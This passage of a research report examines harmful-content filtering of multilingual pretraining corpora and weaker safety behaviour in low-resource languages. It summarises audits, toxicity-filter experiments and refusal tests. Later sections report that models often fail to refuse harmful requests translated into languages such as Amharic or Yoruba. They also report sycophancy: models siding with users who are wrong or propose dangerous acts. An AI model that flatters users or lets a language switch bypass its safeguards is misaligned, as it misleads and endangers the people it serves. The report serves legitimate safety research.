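A volunteer who finds no pornography in 100 random lines has not shown that the corpus has none. Suppose a share p of all lines is pornographic. The chance that 100 random lines include none of them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the solution of:

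(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

Kreutzer's volunteers found no pornography in about 100 lines of mC4's Yoruba subset, which has 46,214 lines. A clean sample of n lines is consistent with a rate of up to about 3/n, so up to about 1,400 lines of the subset could still be pornographic.

Small samples also often miss content that occurs at modest rates. If 1% of a subset is pornographic, a sample of 100 lines will contain none of it 37% of the time. Many of the subsets where the audit found no pornography are therefore compatible with a rate of 1%, the rate in OSCAR's English data.

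High rates are easier to establish. In Oromo, 24 of 100 pairs were pornographic, so the true rate is very likely between 16% and 34%, and the high rate is unlikely to be due to chance. In French OSCAR, the count was five lines out of 100, so the true rate could be about 2% to 11%. That overlaps with the likely range for English, where the audit found 1%, so the audit cannot show that French was worse than English.

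Across the 31 mC4 languages without a word list, the volunteers read roughly 3,400 lines in total and flagged eight. If the rate were 1% in each language, the volunteers would have flagged about 34. The average rate is therefore probably well below 1%, though any single language could be an exception.

These calculations assume that the volunteers recognized every pornographic line. If they missed some, the true rates are higher, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

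### Harms that the auditors did not count

These figures all concern pornography, which website blocklists already target in every language. The audits provide much less information about abuse, for which most languages have no filter.

Kreutzer and colleagues asked volunteers to flag offensive lines, and the average rate was at most 0.18% in any corpus. They published only these averages for each corpus, so readers cannot tell whether Hausa had a higher rate than French. The rates are also probably too low, because many volunteers did not speak the language and each saw single lines without the rest of the page. A volunteer with a dictionary would read the Hausa word *aboki* as "friend" even where the writer meant it as an insult.

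The HPLT inspectors looked for pornography, unnatural text, and text in the wrong language. Neither inspection had a category for abuse or hate, so a racist but fluent Yoruba article would have passed both.

Nobody in these audits counted personal data either. Oepen and colleagues used a program to annotate it in HPLT 3.0, but the program's matches cannot show how many names or medical details it missed. They also excluded documents in which another program found leaked passwords or access keys. None of the three audits had a category for dangerous technical knowledge.

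Adding these categories, which are also the hardest to filter, would make an audit slower and more expensive. A volunteer can recognize pornography at a glance, but deciding whether a Swahili page reveals someone's identity requires reading the whole page, and judging a passage about pathogens requires a specialist.

### Repeated phrases as indirect evidence

Counting phrases is a quick way to check a whole corpus for problems without reading it. For each language in HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues listed the five most common phrases of each length from one to five words. They found adult terms mainly in European languages. The Spanish word for "prostitutes" appeared 549 million times, and "porno" appeared 55 million times in the Finnish data. These signs of poor text were more prominent than in HPLT 2.0.

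The Spanish count is hard to reconcile with the inspection, which found that at most 1% of Spanish documents were pornographic. If all 549 million uses were in 1% of the corpus's 725 million Spanish documents, each of those documents would contain the word about 76 times on average. Spam pages do repeat words in this way. The inspectors may also not have counted escort advertisements as pornography, or may have marked them only as unnatural text.

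Phrase counts can point to possible problems in languages that nobody has inspected. Icelandic has fewer than 400,000 speakers, but its words for "sex", "prostitutes" and "porn" each appeared 6 or 7 million times. Neither HPLT inspection covered Icelandic, so it would be a sensible language to check next.

In several Asian languages, the telltale phrases were about gambling. "Slot online" appeared 33 million times in the Indonesian subset, and the Javanese subset contained phrases about football betting. The Khmer subset contained the English phrase "jackpot party slots" 435,000 times. As with the Wolof fragments, a Khmer word list would not catch a phrase in English. These examples show that commercial spam gets through the filters in these languages, although gambling advertisements are not one of the harms defined in this report.

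In the African languages that Oepen and colleagues give as examples, the common phrases were religious, such as the words for "God" and "Jehovah" in Ewe, Bemba and Tumbuka. This fits the absence of pornography in most of OSCAR's small subsets. But harmful phrases could be present without being common enough to make the list, and in a corpus that is 90% Bible text, almost anything else would be too rare.

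A model's tokenizer offers similar clues when the training data is secret. A tokenizer typically builds its vocabulary by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joining the pieces that occur together most often. A long phrase gets its own token only if it appears very often in the text used to build the vocabulary. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, Chinese speakers looked through the longest Chinese tokens in its vocabulary and found many advertising phrases for pornography and online gambling. Text from spam sites must have been common in the Chinese data used to build the tokenizer.

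This finding shows that spam can get past a leading developer's filters even in Chinese, which has plenty of tools and native speakers to check the results. It is not evidence about low-resource languages, because Chinese is one of the world's best-resourced. It also doesn't prove that the same text was in GPT-4o's training data, because a developer can build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, cleaner one.

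The method would reveal little about Yoruba or Khmer. All languages share one vocabulary, which in GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens, and a phrase from a low-resource language would rarely be common enough to get its own token. If a tokenizer has no obscene Yoruba tokens, the most likely reason is that it has few long Yoruba tokens of any kind.

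## What unfiltered text does to the trained model

A harmful page's effect on a model depends partly on how many times the page is repeated in training, and developers often repeat pages in low-resource languages. Experiments in English show that training on toxic text makes a model's output more toxic. One of them also suggests that this training makes the model easier to correct afterwards, but that may not help languages that get little post-training.

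### How often a model reads each page

The recipe for mT5 raised the size of each language to the power of 0.3, and other developers choose other exponents. If language i has nᵢ tokens and the exponent is a, then:

share of training text = nᵢᵃ / (n₁ᵃ + n₂ᵃ + … + n_Lᵃ)

times the model reads each page = share × total training tokens / nᵢ

An exponent of 1 keeps the languages in their natural proportions, and lower exponents increase the share of languages with less data. *mHuBERT-147* (2024) explains this for a speech model that uses the same rule.

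Suppose a corpus has 1,000 billion tokens of English and 1 billion tokens of a small language, and the developer trains on 1,001 billion tokens. With an exponent of 0.7, English gets a weight of 1,000^0.7, or about 126, and the small language gets a weight of 1. The small language's share is 1/127 of the training tokens, or about 7.9 billion. Only 1 billion exist, so the model trains on each page in that language about eight times.

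| Exponent a | Small language's share of training | Readings of each small-language page | Readings of each English page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8% | 7.9 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 31 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 | 0.89 |

Suppose that 1% of the pages in both languages are abusive, and that only English has a filter, which removes 80% of them. With an exponent of 0.7, training would include about 20 readings of abusive English pages and about 790 readings of abusive pages in the small language for every 10,000 pages collected in each. The repetition gives the model more chances to memorize each page, although the proportion of abuse within the small language stays at 1%.

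Some developers avoid this repetition. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), which describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compares settings equivalent to exponents of about 0.7 and 0.3. The lower exponent improved perplexity on low-resource text from 3.55 to 3.22 but worsened it from 7.47 to 8.42 in one high-resource language. The developers cared more about the high-resource languages, so they decided not to repeat the small ones. The UniMax method of Chung and colleagues is a compromise that caps the number of repeats. With a cap of four, the small language in the example would contribute 4 billion tokens instead of 7.9 billion.

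### Does repetition lead to memorization?

A model has memorized a passage if it can reproduce the passage word for word. *ParaPO* (2025) reports, from a review of earlier work, that models more readily memorize sequences they encounter often, and that larger models memorize more. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) cautions that most of this evidence is observational and that the mechanisms are still poorly understood.

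Small languages show signs of the same problem. *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (2023) describes training a model on mC4 text in five languages, including Gujarati, Gaelic and Swahili. When the small languages got a larger share of the training mix, the model overfitted on them before it had finished learning English. An overfitted model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text, which suggests it is learning particular pages.

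*Shared Path* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured memorization directly in 95 languages. The researchers tested mT5 and several versions of mGPT, another multilingual model trained on mC4. For most languages, they sampled 50,000 passages from mC4, gave mGPT the beginning of each and counted how often it reproduced the next 15 tokens exactly. With the longest prompts, the 13-billion-parameter version did so for 1.56% of passages and the 1.3-billion-parameter version for 0.32%. Fifteen tokens could easily include a name or a phone number that a personal-data filter had missed.

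If repetition were the main cause of memorization, small languages should have the highest rates. But in the version of mGPT that shares mT5's training data, the correlation between a language's number of tokens and its rate of exact memorization was only −0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1. Many low-resource languages had lower rates than high-resource ones. Luo and colleagues then compared only pairs of languages that the model represents in similar ways:

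ρ = Σ(mᵢ − mⱼ)(tᵢ − tⱼ) / √[Σ(mᵢ − mⱼ)² × Σ(tᵢ − tⱼ)²]

Here m is a language's memorization rate, t is its number of training tokens, and the sums run over all pairs of similar languages. A negative ρ means that the language with less text in each pair tends to have a higher memorization rate. ρ was −0.24 for exact memorization and −0.56 for a second measure, based on the probability the model gives to the correct continuation.

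This is some evidence that small languages are more exposed than their larger relatives. However, for exact memorization in mT5, ρ was between −0.15 and 0.12, even though mT5's training repeated text in small languages heavily. The study did not track how often each passage appeared in each model's training, so it does not test the effect of repetition. A direct test would train two models that differ only in the exponent and compare the training text they reproduce.

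### What toxicity filters changed in English models

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each to compare ways of selecting data (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023). To test toxicity filtering, they scored each document with the Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, and removed everything above a chosen threshold. They then gave each model prompts likely to draw out toxic text, including some from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), and measured how often its continuations were toxic. They also trained each model further on labelled examples to see how well it could detect toxicity. All the training data and tests were in English.

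The table shows the results for C4, as percentage changes from a model trained on the unfiltered data.

| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
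| LDNOOBW word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% | not given |
| Reversed filter (removes the least toxic text) | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved the toxic output but removed almost 40% of the text. Some of the drop in question answering may come from having less training data. The loss in detection was largest on the hardest of the four test sets, where the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On another, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

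The word list reduced toxic output about as much as the classifier did at a threshold of 0.7, but it removed 21% of the text, while the classifier removed 14%. If this holds in other languages, a language that has only a word list would lose more text for about the same reduction in toxic output.

Longpre and colleagues also found that filtering for quality increased toxic output. They suggest that books may explain why high-quality text can also be toxic, since books are well edited but often contain strong language and erotic scenes. Many low-resource languages get quality filtering but no toxicity filtering, so their models could end up more toxic than if developers had used neither. But FineWeb2 filters small languages with simple rules about repetition and punctuation, while Longpre and colleagues used a trained quality classifier, so the effect may differ.

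### Whose text the filters remove

Filters can also change how often a corpus mentions different groups of people. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from a 2024 Common Crawl archive. They matched the names in them to a database of people's gender and origin, applied seven filters, and counted how many mentions each filter removed. The table shows four of the filters.

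| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDNOOBW word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| fastText classifier, as in Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

The word list and the fastText classifier removed mentions of women about two to three times as often as mentions of men from the same group. Some of the removed text was pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women mentioned in it. The quality classifier removed more mentions of men, but it kept about 90% of the sentences that other filters flagged as harmful, so it was a poor substitute for a toxicity filter.

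Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models. They used only English pages, so they did not measure whether a toxicity filter would remove a Yoruba article about a Nigerian woman. A language without a toxicity filter at least avoids losing articles this way.

### Filtering translation data in Basque and Kinyarwanda

The most direct evidence from low-resource languages comes from machine translation. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, used the Toxicity-200 word lists to find added toxicity (toxic words that appear only in the translation). They trained separate systems to translate from English into Basque, Kinyarwanda and six other languages or varieties. For each one, they compared unfiltered training data with three filtered versions:

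- The lightest filter removed sentence pairs in which the numbers of listed words on the two sides differed by more than one.
- The middle filter removed every pair with a difference.
- The strictest filter removed every pair with a listed word on either side.

The table gives the number of toxic translations that each system produced in six of the eight cases.

| Language | No filter | Lightest | Middle | Strictest |
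|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 |

The middle filter cut toxic translations by 89% in Basque and 98% in Kinyarwanda. Translation quality barely changed, falling from 50.7 to 50.2 in Basque and from 47.4 to 47.0 in Kinyarwanda on a standard 100-point measure. So a simple word list can greatly reduce toxic translations in a language with no toxicity classifier.

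However, the same lists were used to select the training data and score the results, so an insult missing from the lists would have stayed in the data and gone uncounted in the output. The two lighter filters also would not work on web pages, which have no original to compare them with.

Costa-jussà and colleagues also compared toxic output across languages. They had Meta's No Language Left Behind model translate 472,991 English sentences about people, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. None of the English sentences contained a listed word. The rate of added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% and was above 2% in Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. The languages with the highest rates were mostly low-resource.

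Native speakers reviewed the matches in a few languages and confirmed 94% of them in Kinyarwanda and 99% in Basque. About 1% of all translations in each of these two languages are therefore toxic, compared with 0.2% in French.

The figures for other languages are less certain. Most of the toxic words in Yoruba and Luo corresponded to a word in the sentence template, nearly always "worst", so one doubtful entry on each language's toxic-word list could account for much of its toxicity rate. The comparison also left out Hindi, Bengali, Khmer and 24 other languages because the program could not reliably separate their words.

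These differences between languages do not show that unfiltered data is the cause. Costa-jussà and colleagues trace part of the added toxicity to mistranslation and part to hallucination, where the model produces words unrelated to the original sentence. They left the link between added toxicity and the amount of toxicity in the training data for future work.

### The case for keeping some toxic text

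*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should judge training data by how the model behaves after post-training. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of English text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

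They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Two were forms of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from example answers, and in direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried steering, which pushes the model away from toxicity by changing its internal activity as it writes. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups.

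| Treatment | Model trained on C4 alone | Model trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it, but with every treatment it was less toxic. When 4chan's share of the training data rose above 10%, the steered models became more toxic again.

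Li and colleagues explain this by how a model represents concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has independent directions in its internal activity, so some of them overlap. They measure this overlap as follows:

entanglement of concept i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

A concept's entanglement measures how much its direction in the model overlaps with those of other concepts, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a direction shared with another concept. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept with few training examples was more entangled than the rest, and the overlap shrank as its examples increased. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and pushing the model away from that direction would damage other abilities.

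The evidence from Olmo fits this explanation, but the difference was small. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity recognized toxic text only about one percentage point better, on average, when the model had been trained with 25% 4chan data. Strong steering also raised the model's prediction error on ordinary text from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65.

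### Why this may not help languages with little post-training

The two English experiments had more similar results than their conclusions suggest. In both, toxic training text made models more toxic and better at detecting toxicity when they received no treatment to reduce toxic output. The main difference is that Longpre and colleagues measured toxic output only without such treatment, while Li and colleagues measured it before and after.

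The row for no treatment may therefore be the most relevant one for a language with no post-training, and in that row the unfiltered model does worse. More than 1,600 of the languages in Apertus have no post-training. Li and colleagues tested only English, so applying their result to these languages is an inference.

Post-training in English could still help if the model represents toxicity similarly in every language. Steering against an English insult might then suppress a Swahili one too. But in unlearning experiments by Skow and colleagues, changes made in one language often carried over only partly to others, and the same could happen with toxicity.

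A small language may also have too little toxic text for the model to form a clear concept of toxicity from that language alone. The best mixture in the Olmo experiment contained roughly 2 billion tokens from 4chan. A language with 1 billion tokens, 1% of them abusive, would have only 10 million abusive tokens. Repeating them eight times would raise the total to 80 million without adding new examples, and would make the model more likely to memorize the abusive pages.

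Steering also needs labelled text. To find the parts of the model that respond to toxicity, Li and colleagues used 8,960 English texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The AfriHate tweets could supply such labels for some African languages, though very few of the Yoruba tweets are labelled as hate.

To settle the question, researchers could train two models, one with toxic Swahili text and one without, give both the same post-training in English, and compare their output in Swahili. Even if the model trained on toxic text did better, that would not justify leaving in personal data. Training on examples of insults may be necessary for a model to recognize them, but training on text about a named woman's HIV treatment serves no similar purpose.

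## Refusal in low-resource languages and its link to the training data

Toxic pretraining text makes a model's output more toxic, at least in English, but a chatbot can still refuse to produce the harmful text it has learned to write. In 2026 tests, three small open models refused 88% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and only 44% of the same requests in low-resource ones. Missing filters may contribute to this gap. But low-resource languages also have a smaller amount of ordinary text, fewer safety examples and weaker guard models, and there is better evidence for these causes.

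### How often models refuse

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 relevant studies, selected from about 1,500 papers in three databases. Across those studies, models that decline a request in English often comply with it in a low-resource language. African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions.

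Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, compared refusal rates across 23 languages. They tested three open models from 2024: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each language, translated from English with Google Translate. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in languages that make up more than 1% of Common Crawl, 78.9% in languages that make up 0.1% to 1%, and 43.9% in languages below 0.1%.

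The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model refused in seven of the languages, with the share of harmless prompts it refused in brackets.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% (0.4%) | 97.9% (2.0%) | 92.7% (0.4%) |
| Japanese | 80.8% (0.8%) | 89.7% (2.4%) | 57.0% (0.6%) |
| Hindi | 66.3% (3.4%) | 92.7% (1.4%) | 67.0% (1.2%) |
| Swahili | 22.9% (9.0%) | 86.2% (1.0%) | 38.6% (0.8%) |
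| Khmer | 31.1% (7.0%) | 74.3% (5.4%) | 44.8% (5.2%) |
| Amharic | 4.4% (5.4%) | 72.7% (14.4%) | 9.8% (7.0%) |
| Yoruba | 43.5% (39.8%) | 66.6% (30.4%) | 20.8% (9.8%) |

Refusal rates on harmless prompts show whether a model is refusing selectively. Qwen refused a larger share of harmful prompts in Yoruba (43.5%) than in Swahili, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless Yoruba prompts. In Amharic, it refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones.

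Refusal rates also differ widely between models. Gemma refused 86% of harmful Swahili prompts and Qwen refused 23%, although both developers had the same Swahili web to draw on. A language's share of the web doesn't fully predict the refusal rate either. Llama refused 76.6% of harmful prompts in Hebrew but a smaller share in Japanese, a high-resource language.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal. When people checked 600 of the replies in low-resource languages, they agreed with it 92.5% of the time. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, only GPT-4o-mini had counted the reply as a refusal, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower. But a reply that isn't a refusal may still be too garbled to help anyone.

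These models are small and two years old, and Aziz and colleagues warn that the largest current models may work differently. Research on attempts to bypass refusal has also generally found low-resource languages more vulnerable, although according to Onuoha and colleagues the gap is smaller in newer commercial models.

### Requests that speakers wrote themselves

A translated English prompt may not resemble anything a speaker of the language would ask. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) therefore provides 2,951 prompts written directly in Albanian. They cover 11 kinds of harm, with 395 prompts about self-harm, and average fewer than nine words or word pieces, like ordinary questions to a chatbot. All are in Standard Albanian, so they leave out the slang and dialect in which people often express harmful ideas. Developers can use the dataset to measure refusal in Albanian,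 but it doesn't include results for any model.

LinguaSafe, a 2025 benchmark that Lemofouet and colleagues include in their review, combines translated, locally adapted and originally written prompts in 12 languages, including Bengali and Malay.

Aziz and colleagues also tested their three models on prompts from the IndoSafety benchmark, which native speakers had written or edited. The benchmark covers formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Qwen refused 6.0% of the harmful prompts, Gemma 14.9% and Llama 16.2%, far below their rates on translated prompts in most languages. However, some of the prompts concern false information or relying too much on a chatbot, where a good reply might correct the user instead of refusing.

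Some harms would not appear in a translated test. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. Refusal training on English requests is unlikely to cover those products.

### Agreeing with the user

Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied a related weakness in 38 languages. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong or propose something harmful. Because small models write some languages badly, the team did not ask for free answers. They gave each model a prompt with two ready-made replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing, and calculated how probable the model found each:

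S(reply) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | the prompt and the tokens before tokenᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the reply. A model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if S is higher for the agreeing reply.

The team divided the languages into 19 high-resource ones, 14 with moderate or limited data (such as Hindi and Tamil) and five that are almost absent from post-training (such as Khmer and Lao). The last two columns show how many percentage points the rate rose from the first group to the third.

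| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 languages, such as Hindi | 5 languages, such as Khmer | Rise on neutral topics | Rise on dangerous topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 12.7 | 13.7 |
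| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 34.6 | 40.9 |

A model that could not tell the two replies apart would choose the agreeing one about half the time. Four of the six rates for languages such as Khmer are between 45% and 57%, so much of the increase could come from poor understanding rather than a stronger bias toward agreeing. Poor understanding alone does not easily explain the worst cases, where models agreed with more than 70% of the prompts on dangerous topics.

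The last two columns show that, for most of the models, the rise is about as large on topics like entertainment as on topics like illegal activities and drugs. If harmful text left in the Khmer corpus were the main cause, the rise should be larger on the harmful topics. A general weakness in Khmer fits this pattern better, although the test measures agreement and not refusal.

Shah and colleagues point to tokenizers as one source of that weakness. In Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy was more common in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more tokens. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, showed no increase in sycophancy in the group that includes Hindi and Tamil but a very large increase in the group that includes Khmer. The team calls this causal evidence for the tokenizer's role, but Sarvam-M was also trained on more Indian-language text, so the comparison cannot separate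 the tokenizer's effect from that of the training data.

### Is there too little text to learn from?

Lemofouet and colleagues list several causes of weak refusal, including uneven pretraining data, too few preference judgments from native speakers, and safety training that does not carry over between languages. Uneven pretraining data is the closest of these to a missing filter, but none of them is the same as one.

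In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the same harmful prompts in high-resource and low-resource languages. In the low-resource languages, it gave harmful answers more often and followed instructions less well. They then tried to reduce the harmful answers through post-training, with methods including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Training in a high-resource language made the model less harmful, but training in a low-resource language brought little or no improvement. They concluded that the model had seen too little of the low-resource language in pretraining for post-training to work.

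This explanation concerns how much text there is, not how clean it is. A filter can only remove text, so if Shen and colleagues are right, a filter with low precision could weaken refusal by making a small corpus smaller. Filtering would help only if the harmful pages weakened refusal more than the loss of text did.

### Models can register harm and still not refuse

Aziz and colleagues tested whether models fail to recognize harmful requests in low-resource languages, or recognize them and answer anyway. They recorded a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers called h, at the end of each prompt. They then averaged it over harmful prompts (μ_H) and over harmless ones (μ_N) in the ten high-resource languages. The difference between the averages gives a direction, v, and each new prompt x gets a score for how far it lies along that direction:

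v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

In most of the 23 languages, including languages where the model seldom refused, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. When the team removed this direction from the models' activity, refusal of harmful prompts in high-resource languages fell to almost zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. The direction therefore affects refusal as well as predicting harm.

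However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses any prompt that scores above 6, and that harmful and harmless prompts average 10 and 2 in English but 5 and 1 in Yoruba. The scores still separate harmful from harmless prompts in Yoruba, but the model answers most of the harmful ones because they score below 6. Language identification had a similar problem, since a cut-off that suited Arabic would have discarded most Swahili pages.

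To correct the cut-off, Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' internal activity in high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language. During each reply, they added the harm direction if the classifier had flagged the prompt and removed it if not. Average refusal of harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. This gain required no new pretraining, which suggests that the problem can be reduced even when there is little text in a language.

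After the correction, the models still failed to refuse about a third of harmful prompts, for reasons that differed by model. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still failed to refuse. It had flagged about two thirds of those that Qwen failed to refuse. Qwen refused only 38% of the harmful Amharic prompts that the classifier flagged.

The harmful and harmless prompts used in this method came from different collections, so the direction may partly reflect topic or style. Still, *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that fits the same explanation. The middle layers reflected a request's content more strongly than its language, while the final layers reflected its language more strongly. A model could therefore represent a Swahili and an English request alike in its middle layers and still respond to them differently.

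These results suggest that post-training has not reached the low-resource languages, but they do not establish what role filtering plays. Unfiltered abuse in the training data might lower the scores of harmful Yoruba prompts by making such text look ordinary. But a corpus dominated by Bible pages could also lower them, because the model would have seen few harmful examples in Yoruba. Similarly, the English model trained without 4chan text had a less distinct concept of toxicity.

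### Missing safety examples

If post-training is the weak point, the supply of safety examples matters. Onuoha and her co-authors audited 20 safety datasets that cover Hausa, Swahili or French. They recorded 31 facts about each language in each dataset and checked the papers' claims against the files the developers had released. In the table, "native" means that people wrote the text in that language, and "adapted" means that translators changed it to suit local culture.

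| Type of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

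Neither Hausa nor Swahili has any native examples of self-harm or sexual content. People often discuss these topics indirectly, so examples translated from English may miss the words that a Hausa speaker would use. The amount of web text does not fully explain the gaps. Swahili has native examples of misinformation, which researchers collected because of a particular election, while French has none despite having more web text.

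The translated material is also uneven. One project used the same process to make safety data for Hausa and Swahili and set a minimum translation score of 70. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and its Hausa ones scored 66.4, which is below the minimum, but it released both. Another project describes 986 Hausa prompts in its paper but has published only 300.

The audit covers datasets described in papers and does not measure how the shortage affects models. Gemma's 86% refusal rate in Swahili suggests that a large developer can do well despite the gaps, through private data or better transfer from other languages. The obvious test is whether refusal is weakest for harms that have no examples in the datasets, but the audit found no self-harm prompts in Hausa with which to run it.

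The shortage also affects filtering. Examples of sexual content in Hausa could be used both to train a pornography filter and to teach a model to refuse, and the tweets in AfriHate could be used the same way for abuse. A language without such examples is therefore likely to have both weak filters and weak refusal, even if neither causes the other.

### Three chances to stop a harmful answer

A harmful request leads to a harmful answer only if the model is able to give one, does not refuse, and has no guard model that blocks the answer:

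P(harmful answer) = P(able) × P(not refused | able) × P(not blocked | able and not refused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Pretraining filters mainly affect the first factor, post-training the second, and the guard model the third. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Case | Able | Not refused | Not blocked | Harmful answers per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 25 |
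| Low-resource language | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 900 |
| Same, after a filter halves the model's ability | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 450 |
| Same, with refusal as good as in English | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 150 |
| Same, with a guard as good as in English | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 150 |
| Same, but the model is much less fluent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 180 |

Refusal and the guard each fail six times as often in the low-resource language, so together they let through 36 times as many harmful answers. With these numbers, repairing either one would prevent more harmful answers than a training-data filter that halved the model's ability. The filter would matter more in a downloadable model, which users can run without the guard.

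#### Guard models in few languages

The guard's weakness in the example reflects gaps in the training data. PolyGuard's training set, which Onuoha and her co-authors describe as the largest for multilingual guard models, has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, but none in Hausa or Swahili. UbuntuGuard, a 2026 project for African languages, has 1,656 training examples in Hausa, all synthetic and machine-translated.

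Regional data can make a safety filter much more effective. Lemofouet and colleagues report that SEALGuard, which was trained on nine languages, improved on the success rate of Meta's Llama Guard by 48% in Southeast Asian languages. The audit includes nothing comparable for Hausa or Swahili.

#### Mistakes that coincide

The factors have to be conditional because the same requests may get past both refusal and the guard. Suppose half of all harmful requests are plain and half use local idioms. The model fails to refuse 10% of the plain requests and 50% of the idiomatic ones, and the guard misses 20% of the plain ones and all of the idiomatic ones. On average, refusal fails 30% of the time and the guard 60%, as in the table. Multiplying those averages suggests that 18% of requests would get past both, but the true figure is higher:

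0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.26

For a model that can answer half of the requests of each kind, the number of harmful answers rises from 900 to 1,300 per 10,000.

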